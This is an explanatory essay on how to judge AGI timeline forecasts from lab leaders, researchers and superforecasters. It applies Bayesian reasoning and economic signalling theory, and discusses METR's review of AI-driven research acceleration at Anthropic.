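# Assigning credibility to AI researchers, forecasters and lab leaders on AGI timing

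## Three groups that date AGI, and what they now say

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Nobody has defined that threshold exactly or knows when AI will reach it, but many people publish dates. In the autumn of 2026, the head of one leading laboratory put AGI two or three years away, and the president of another thought his company had already built it. A large panel of experts had given a median date of 2050 that spring. Governments, firms and individuals make plans that depend on which of these views is closest to the truth, but few of them can check the technical case themselves, so they have to judge the sources.

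### Who gives the dates

Most of the dates in public debate come from three groups. The first group, lab leaders, consists of the chief executives and founders who speak for companies building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The best known are Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They give dates in magazine profiles, podcasts, conference talks and product launches, usually as a loose phrase such as "two to three years" with no probability. They see unreleased models and internal measurements that outsiders do not, but their companies also gain when investors, customers and recruits believe AGI is close.

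AI researchers build and study AI systems in universities and companies. Most never give an interview about AGI, and the public hears from them through surveys of hundreds or thousands of researchers that report the median answer. They know how the technology works, but few have practice in turning that knowledge into probabilities, and question wording affects their answers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the shift from wording alone at ten to fifteen years.

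Generalist forecasters are practised at giving probabilities on many subjects, from elections to epidemics, but have no special training in AI. Those with the best records in past forecasting tournaments are called superforecasters. Their estimated dates for AGI appear on forecasting websites and in reports by research groups that recruit them. Their strength is a measured record of accurate probabilities. Critics usually object that they earned this record on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and that they are outsiders to AI.

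The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. Many researchers work for the labs, and some expert panels include economists and company executives. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, was written by specialists in forecasting AI who fit none of the three groups neatly.

### The dates as of late 2026

The fullest recent figures for researchers and forecasters come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so they only roughly represent AI researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the definition of AGI it used. The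 system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

The institute then asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and in what year that will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% probability. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters, outsiders with a reputation for caution, also gave 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047. That three-year gap is small compared with the spread within either group.

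The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and they gave a one-in-five chance that it won't (or that the panel will never agree it has). An 80% chance that it arrives, times a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, gives a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the experts' 50% in 2050 and their 75% in 2065 puts that at about 2057. This estimate is rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Still, a headline reading "experts expect AGI by 2050" would put the date about seven years too early.

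The question also has a built-in delay. A majority of a mixed panel might take one or more years to concede that a system meets the standard, so a panelist who expects AGI to arrive in 2045 could honestly answer 2048.

Lab leaders' dates are some twenty years earlier. Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that he now expects AGI in two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed what he calls the Einstein Test. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* describes it as training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915.

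"I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said in the same interview. According to a report by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years, said three to five years in June, give or take one, and said two to three in October. These estimates count from the day he spoke, so they have to be converted to calendar years before they can be compared. The careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours recalls that Hassabis was already saying "3–5 years" in early 2025, which pointed to 2028 to 2030. The same phrase in June 2026 pointed to 2029 to 2031, and the October estimate points to 2028 to 2029, back within his original range. Over the whole period, his range has narrowed but its center has hardly moved. Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the estimates in between are less certain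 than the first and last.

Amodei's best-known date is older. At Davos in January 2025, according to Kanchwala, he said AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028. Altman's latest statement contains no date. On a podcast released on December 6, 2026, he said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity." *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand. Because it also has no agreed threshold, nobody will be able to judge whether Altman was right.

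Some of the gap between the surveys and the lab leaders' statements may also come from timing. LEAP's panel answered in the spring, and the lab leaders spoke after new models had come out over the summer and autumn.

### When two people mean different things by AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI ("I think we're there"), but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans.

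The interview in which Hassabis put AGI two to three years away came out seven weeks later, when Astra was already public. He and Brockman could have agreed on everything Astra can and cannot do and still have given different dates, because a system can be smarter than most people in most respects and yet lack some ability that the human mind has. A model that drafts contracts, lays out circuit boards and improves a theorem might meet Brockman's standard, but it would not meet Hassabis's unless it could also produce something like general relativity from the physics of 1911. So some of the two or three years between their dates, perhaps all of it, comes from their different definitions of AGI.

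Brockman was fairly open about this. At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that AGI had arrived, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft) and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept." In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That is harsh, but when someone claims to have reached AGI without offering a test, listeners mostly learn what that person counts as AGI.

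The definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest. LEAP's includes a cost limit, so a system that passed Hassabis's Einstein Test at a thousand times a physicist's salary would fail it. A cheap system that did every office job well but never had an original idea about physics could pass LEAP's test and fail Hassabis's. Sarma and colleagues use a third standard, doing most economically valuable work at or above human level, which they liken to the one in OpenAI's founding charter. LEAP's write-up is also inconsistent, since a footnote refers to beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, while the main text uses the 90th percentile. Surveys of AI researchers have produced medians as far apart as 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, although the two events sound much alike.

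Definitions probably account for little of the larger gap, the twenty years between Hassabis and the LEAP panel. His standard is about as demanding as the panel's, and more demanding in its call for scientific originality, yet his date is far earlier. The cost limit and the wait for a majority to agree might explain a few years. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions account for some of the disagreement in the field, but that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. (Language models did most of the drafting of that review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The credibility of forecasters matters for the disagreement that remains, which is about the world rather than definitions.

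### How to read a forecast

Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred different events a 70% chance, about seventy should occur. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions, and AGI is a single event that has not happened. Nobody therefore has a calibration record on AGI dates, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Superforecasters have shown good calibration on other questions, but how well that carries over to AGI is an open question. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being informative. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

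A selection effect arises when the people who give their views are not typical of those who could have been asked. Hardly anyone who thought AGI was a century away would have founded a company to build it, so agreement among several founders that it is near is weaker evidence than it looks, even if they are all sincere. Forecasts can have the same problem. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, the community's date for a strong form of AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. A few months later, LEAP's superforecasters gave a date of 2047. The two questions define AGI differently, which must explain some of the fourteen-year gap. But Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to answer the AGI question, whereas LEAP recruits its panel in advance.

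A forecast's date may be a median or a most likely year. A median year splits the probability in half, so AGI is as likely to come by then as after. The most likely year is the single year with the highest probability. The two can be far apart because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take a very long time. In LEAP's figures, the experts put a quarter of their conditional probability on the eleven years before their median of 2050 and the next quarter on the fifteen years after it. That is about 2.3% a year before the median and 1.7% a year after it, so their most likely year is probably somewhat before 2050, and even that year would have only a percent or two of the probability. Someone who names a "most likely year" may therefore seem to expect AGI sooner than someone who names a median, even if they believe the same thing. A scenario's date may be neither of these. *AI 2027* depicts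 an AI that codes better than any human arriving about a year and a half earlier than its writers expected, as 80,000 Hours points out. When a lab leader says "two to three years," he could mean a median, a most likely case or the earliest date he thinks plausible, and he seldom specifies which.

Assigning credibility to such a statement means deciding how far it should move one's own estimate. Suppose a listener starts from the forecast of LEAP's experts. After allowing for the one-in-five chance that AGI never arrives this century, they give it roughly a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, assuming the first quarter of their probability is spread evenly over the years up to 2039. The listener then reads that Hassabis expects AGI by about the end of 2029. Assume for simplicity that both mean the same thing by AGI. A listener who dismisses him stays at 5%, while one who takes him entirely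 at his word moves most of the way to certainty. One who ends at 8% has given him a little credit, and one who ends at 40% has given him a great deal. The same listener might revise an estimate a lot based on what Hassabis says DeepMind's models can do today, but only slightly based on what he says about 2029.

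## How much a statement should move a listener who knows the speaker's interests

When Hassabis says "two to three years", a listener learns from the statement only to the extent that he would have said something else had AGI been further off, so his sincerity matters less than it seems. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability that a person would make a statement if the claim is true by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false. At a ratio of 1, the statement is equally likely either way, and a listener should ignore it.

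The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. By Bayes' theorem, the listener's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Goldman (2001) treats an expert's opinion as evidence in this way in *Experts*, a philosopher's guide for laypeople faced with authorities who disagree.

### A worked example

Suppose a listener gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years, then hears from either a lab leader who gains if people believe AGI is close or a source with nothing at stake. The numbers and people here are hypothetical.

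| Speaker and statement | Chance of saying it if AGI is within five years | Chance of saying it if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leader: "soon" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 34% |
| Lab leader: "not soon" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Disinterested source: "soon" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 53% |
| Disinterested source: "not soon" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 11% |

When AGI is near, the leader is more likely than the disinterested source to say so (0.95 against 0.80), but his "soon" is much weaker evidence because he would probably say it even if AGI were not near. His "not soon" is slightly stronger evidence than the disinterested source's. In this example he says "soon" about 85% of the time, so hearing it should change a listener's estimate only a little. Hearing "not soon", as happens in the other 15% of cases, should change it much more, because the two possible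 new estimates, weighted by how often each would come up, must average to the original 30%.

Stock analysts are an example of a source that nearly always gives the same answer. According to *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism*, only 4% of their recommendations between 1995 and 2001 were "underperform" or "sell," so an investor could learn little from a "buy" but a good deal from a "sell." Goldman cites a similar pattern in economic analyses of new cancer drugs, where 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not fully explain that gap, since a company could choose to study only its more promising drugs.

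The result for the leader's "soon" depends heavily on the 0.80. If the figure were 0.50, for a leader more willing to disappoint his investors, "soon" would raise the estimate to 45%. At 0.90, it would raise it to only 31%. Two people who agree on what a leader said and how much he knows can still disagree about whether to believe him because they disagree about this number. The best guide to it is how often he has said "soon" about things that then failed to arrive.

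Because the founder of an AI lab will call AGI near in almost any circumstances, listeners learn more from a change in his dates than from their nearness. The center of Hassabis's range has hardly moved since early 2025, so someone who already knew his view then had little reason to move far in October 2026. (A date that doesn't slip as it approaches is still mild evidence in its own favor, because it could have slipped.)

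### When talk is free

A lab leader who names a date in an interview faces no direct penalty if the date proves wrong. Economists call such statements cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much of this talk a rational listener can believe. In their model, a sender knows some quantity and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender wants the receiver to act as if the quantity were somewhat higher or lower than it is, and the receiver knows this.

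Suppose a leader knows exactly when AGI will arrive, while the listener considers every date in the next twenty years equally likely. The leader wants the listener to believe it will arrive two years earlier than it will. If listeners took exact dates at face value, a leader who knew AGI was ten years away would say eight. Listeners would learn to add two years, so he would say six, and they would learn to add four. Whatever correction they apply, he has a reason to give a still earlier date, so exact dates stop being informative.

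Listeners who know a leader's interests can still believe a vague statement. Suppose the leader says only "soon" or "later," and listeners take "soon" to mean anything up to fourteen years and "later" to mean fourteen to twenty. They expect AGI at the middle of the range, which is seven years for "soon" and seventeen for "later." A leader who knows the answer is fourteen would like them to believe twelve, which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by switching words. He prefers to say "soon" if he knows the date is earlier than that and "later" if it is later, so he uses both words truthfully.

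If the leader's bias shrinks to one year, three ranges become possible: up to about eleven years, eleven to seventeen, and seventeen to twenty. If it grows to five years or more, no message carries any information. Sobel and Crawford proved the general result, that messages can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

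"Soon" also covers the widest range in this example. A speaker who leans toward early dates can be more precise about late ones, which fits the lopsided ratios in the table. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found a stricter limit on what analysts can convey when investors don't know whether an analyst's interests match their own. Under certain conditions, an analyst with no wish to mislead can credibly convey bad news but never good news, because analysts who do wish to mislead would use the same words. By the same reasoning, an honest lab leader who is convinced that AGI is two years away may be unable to persuade a careful outsider by anything he says.

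The cheap-talk model assumes that the sender knows the truth, that the receiver knows the size of the sender's bias, and that there is only one receiver. These assumptions fail for AGI dates. No lab leader knows when AGI will arrive, so "two to three years" may be vague simply because his own knowledge is. Outsiders can only guess the size of his bias, and he talks to investors, recruits, customers and legislators all at once. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey with the same title as the original paper, describe an analysis by Farrell and Gibbons of a sender with two audiences. In some cases he can be truthful in public but not with either audience in private, because the exaggeration that would help him with one would hurt him with the other. In other cases, he could be truthful with the first audience alone, but not once a second is added. A leader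 who wanted investors to expect AGI early and legislators to expect it late would have some reason to tell the truth in public, but that depends on his actual incentives.

Misreporting can also hurt the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyzes this case, which lies between talk that carries no penalty and statements that cannot be false. A leader who repeatedly misses his predicted dates loses some of his standing, though a vague personal forecast with no agreed test does it very little harm.

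People in experiments are less strategic than the theory predicts. Blume and colleagues report a study by Cai and Wang in which a sender saw one of five numbers and sent a message about it to a receiver. Even when their interests were so far apart that rational receivers should have ignored the messages, senders were more truthful and receivers more credulous than predicted. In a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers could describe an asset as low, medium or high in quality, whether or not that was true. Buyers believed them often enough to bid more than many of the assets were worth. If lab leaders and their audiences behave the same way, leaders' claims that AGI is coming soon are more truthful than they would be if leaders were purely strategic, but the public still believes them too readily.

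Professional listeners may do better. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) found that large institutional traders allow for the upward bias in stock recommendations, which is probably strongest when the analyst's firm is also underwriting the stock. Hefei Wang found that recommendations from these conflicted analysts differ from other analysts' only in the "Strong Buy" category, and that they underperform by more when uncertainty is greater. The second finding suggests that AGI dates from speakers with a stake in them may be especially unreliable, because AGI timing is very uncertain.

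### When others can check the evidence

Lab leaders also offer evidence that outsiders can check, such as benchmark scores and working products. The useful theory for such evidence assumes that speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman (1981) illustrates it with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and the buyer can count them afterward. If the seller says "at least six," the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty. Because the seller knows the buyer will reason this way, the seller states the true number.

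Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman facing a customer whose "extreme skepticism" leads her to assume that anything he withholds is unfavorable. The salesman's best strategy is then to disclose everything. Milgrom also considered a customer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman presents the most favorable ones, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest she was shown. This is a good way to read a product launch. If a lab announces eight benchmark scores, a reader should assume that the model's results on comparable, unreported tests were no better than the worst of the eight.

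The date itself does not fit this theory. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world," which is too vague to verify. "AGI in two to three years" is similarly vague if the speaker names no test. A leader could make the claim easier to verify by naming an exact test and a deadline, and could promise to pay if he turned out to be wrong. By Grossman's reasoning, if a seller could cheaply offer such a warranty and does not, listeners should count that against him. When a quality is hard to describe, like how well a car is built, Grossman has the seller guarantee something buyers can observe, like the absence of breakdowns. A lab leader could likewise guarantee a nearer milestone than AGI, such as a model that completes a month-long software project unaided by a certain date.

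Silence about internal results is harder to interpret than silence about apples. Milgrom points out that his main result requires a customer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," and outsiders usually can't tell which tests a lab has run. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyzes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability, and the lab's test is conclusive 60% of the time. If the lab says nothing, a listener's estimate that the model has the ability should fall from 50% to 29%, not to zero.

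Labs also have an innocent reason to keep internal evidence private, because rivals would learn from anything they published. A lab leader's failure to publish such evidence for his date is therefore only weak evidence against that date. If an auditor with full access reported that no such evidence existed, that would be much stronger evidence against it.

### Bias and noise

Likelihood ratios suit claims that are either true or false. For dates, it is easier to work in years and to separate bias, which is a consistent error in one direction, from noise, which is scatter that averages out. If a leader always named a date six years too early, a listener could add six years and lose no information. The date is less useful when the listener doesn't know whether to add two years or ten.

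The total of two independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose an insider's estimates scatter by 3 years around their usual bias, and a listener who has corrected for that bias is still unsure of its size by 4 years. The total error is √(3² + 4²), or 5 years. An outsider with no stake in the answer but limited knowledge of the technology might have estimates that scatter by 8 years and a bias that the listener knows only to within 6, for a total error of √(8² + 6²), or 10 years. The insider is the better guide in this case despite his motive. The best weights for independent estimates are inversely proportional to the square of their errors, so the insider should get four times the outsider's weight.

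A speaker with nothing to gain can still be biased. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues from psychological evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. A forecaster who thinks new technologies always take longer than their inventors promise is also biased, and nobody has measured that bias for AGI.

The insider keeps his advantage until the listener's uncertainty about his bias exceeds about nine and a half years. That uncertainty could easily be that large for AGI dates, because a leader may say "three years" when the technology is thirty years away. The error is also lopsided, since a forecast of three years can be too late by at most three years but too early by decades. The square-root rule still gives the typical size of the error, but that single number no longer describes the error well.

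Hearing from more people reduces noise but not a bias they share. If ten insiders with the same bias each gave a date, averaging the dates would cut the noise from 3 years to about 1. The listener's uncertainty about the bias would still be 4 years, so the total error would only fall from 5 years to 4.1.

Subtracting a speaker's bias also works only if the speaker doesn't change his forecast in response. A sincere optimist will give the same date however much listeners discount it, but a strategic speaker who expects the discount will name an even earlier one, as in the cheap-talk example. Given the selection effect among founders, some of the bias in lab leaders' dates is probably sincere, and a listener who can estimate the size of that part can correct for it.

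### How a layperson can judge rival experts

Most listeners don't have the inputs for all these calculations: how much a source knows, how biased it is and how often it has been right. Goldman asks how a novice could learn these things without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the rival experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

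Novices have trouble using experts' arguments because many of the premises are technical. Goldman suggests watching how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, a novice has some reason to trust the first, even without being able to check the answers. He warns against being impressed by speed and polish, which good debaters and well-coached witnesses also have. An interview in which a lab leader faces no informed opponent provides no evidence of this kind, however fluent the leader is.

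Agreement among experts adds weight only if they reached their views at least partly independently. A guru's followers add nothing to what the guru has already said, and sources that share evidence add less than independent ones would. Credentials such as a doctorate in machine learning or a superforecaster's title are of limited use in judging AGI dates because they certify skills other than predicting when AGI will arrive.

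Goldman notes that a speaker's interests are among the easiest things for a novice to discover. He worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because experts who share it will confirm one another's claims. A research community that competes for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence, especially to outsiders. In AI, that concern would apply to academics as well as companies.

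Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Only specialists can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see the answer. People who are repeatedly right about such things must have some real method. Their success is stronger evidence when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor finds the one medicine among thousands that works. Being right about "soon" or "not soon" is weaker evidence, because someone guessing between two answers will often be right. Predictions about AGI timing can't be checked yet, so any track record has to come from other questions.

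Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed" on whether novices can reach a better-justified judgment when experts conflict. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, but grants that judging the experts is more promising than judging the issue itself, where the experts' training gives them an advantage. Most people who want a view on AGI dates have only these two ways to form one.

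### Discounting by motive, and its abuse

A speaker's interests are easy to misuse because they are easy to find. A critic can name a motive for anyone who speaks about AGI. He can say that a founder who predicts it soon wants investors, and that one who predicts it later wants legislators to leave him alone. He can also say that an academic skeptic is protecting a reputation for skepticism, or that a forecasting group wants clients. A listener who discounts statements by motive can dismiss everyone he disagrees with without considering their arguments. Besides, having a motive to say something doesn't make it false.

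The arithmetic limits this abuse. A motive makes a speaker more likely to say "soon" when it is false, which pushes the likelihood ratio down toward 1. It cannot push the ratio below 1 unless the speaker is more likely to say "soon" when AGI is far away than when it is near, which would be strange to believe about anyone. A listener who starts at 30% therefore has reason to stay close to 30% because of the speaker's motive, but no reason to drop to 20%.

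A speaker's motive matters only for what the listener takes on trust. If a lab leader points to a result that outsiders can reproduce, his stake in it doesn't matter. Goldman gives interests weight when they differ appreciably between rival experts, so a critic who names a motive on one side also has to look for one on the other.

If a lab leader's statement that AGI is "not soon" would be evidence about timing, then his saying "soon" must be evidence too, even if it raises a listener's probability only from 30% to 34%. If the chance of his saying "soon" is 0.95 whether or not AGI is near, then the chance of his saying "not soon" is 0.05 either way, and neither statement is evidence. Yet most people who dismiss a lab leader's optimism would quote him if he announced that AGI was twenty years off, which is inconsistent with giving his "soon" no weight.

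## What people inside the labs can see that others cannot

Outsiders know what stake a lab leader has in his forecast, but they can't see much of the information he has. People inside a frontier lab can see its unreleased models, internal test results, plans for the next training runs, computing power on order, and measurements of how much AI speeds up its own staff. How much this helps them depends on how far ahead they are forecasting.

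### How far ahead each kind of knowledge reaches

An employee who uses an unreleased model knows what it can do before the public does. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and refinement before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, as Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Some recent gaps look much smaller. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) compared internal and public Anthropic models that carried the same date and found their benchmark scores only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, which is about three weeks of progress at the company's recent pace of about 29 points a year.

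A lab can also keep a model for its own use indefinitely. Of the 25 researchers Field and his co-authors interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to reserve more of their best coding and research systems for themselves. Twelve interviewees mentioned the advantage this would give a lab over its competitors, and ten mentioned scarce computing power, which a lab can use for its own research or for serving customers. But ten thought the need for revenue and investment would push labs to release these systems. If the majority is right, outsiders will learn less from each launch than they do now.

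Internal test results give insiders about the same head start as access to the unreleased models, but a series of results can reveal a trend before the public can see it. In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, published scores for several unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models' scores rule that out because they kept climbing faster than the old trend.

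Knowing a lab's training plans lets insiders see further ahead by roughly the length of the next run or two, perhaps a year. Knowing its orders for chips and data centers lets them see further still, because a lab has to place those orders a year or more before it can use the equipment. Outsiders can see some of this, since large data centers are hard to hide, but they can't see how a lab divides its computing power between training models, running experiments and serving customers.

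The speed-up of a lab's own staff could matter longest, because it affects how quickly all later progress arrives, but it is also the hardest to measure. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a staff survey. In a review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people seldom give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." The safety research group Redwood Research had similar doubts when Anthropic put the productivity gain from Mythos at a factor of four. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company what question it had put to its staff, how long they had spent answering, and what senior people such as Jared Kaplan themselves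 believed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI usage. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. The evaluators didn't try the unreleased models themselves, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they hadn't asked to.

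Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable answers. METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks wider ability in the real world.

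The public part of the case depends mostly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of those choices fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

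METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life." Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

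Readers can't check most of this. The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own.

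Everyone else therefore has to take METR's estimate mainly on trust. It deserves more weight than the same claim from Anthropic, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and had much less to gain from the answer. METR did have some stake in it. It acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could lose it access to companies in future, and Anthropic had offered one of the evaluators a job, which that person declined. A bigger weakness is that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, which gave it some influence over what METR saw. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had read it.

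METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two, and press coverage such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

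The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public learned this sixteen weeks later, on November 5. In this case the insider had understated the pace of progress, so a listener who discounted the statement as hype would have moved further from the truth.

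Anthropic's own position changed quickly after that. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, interpreted METR's public report as showing that Anthropic had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On November 10, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

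### From a faster lab to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts that same day in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of anyone in the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

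METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The group combined METR's twofold acceleration with its guess of an 80% share for AI, and concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (presumably because 2^0.8 is about 1.74). Even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model, which was less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

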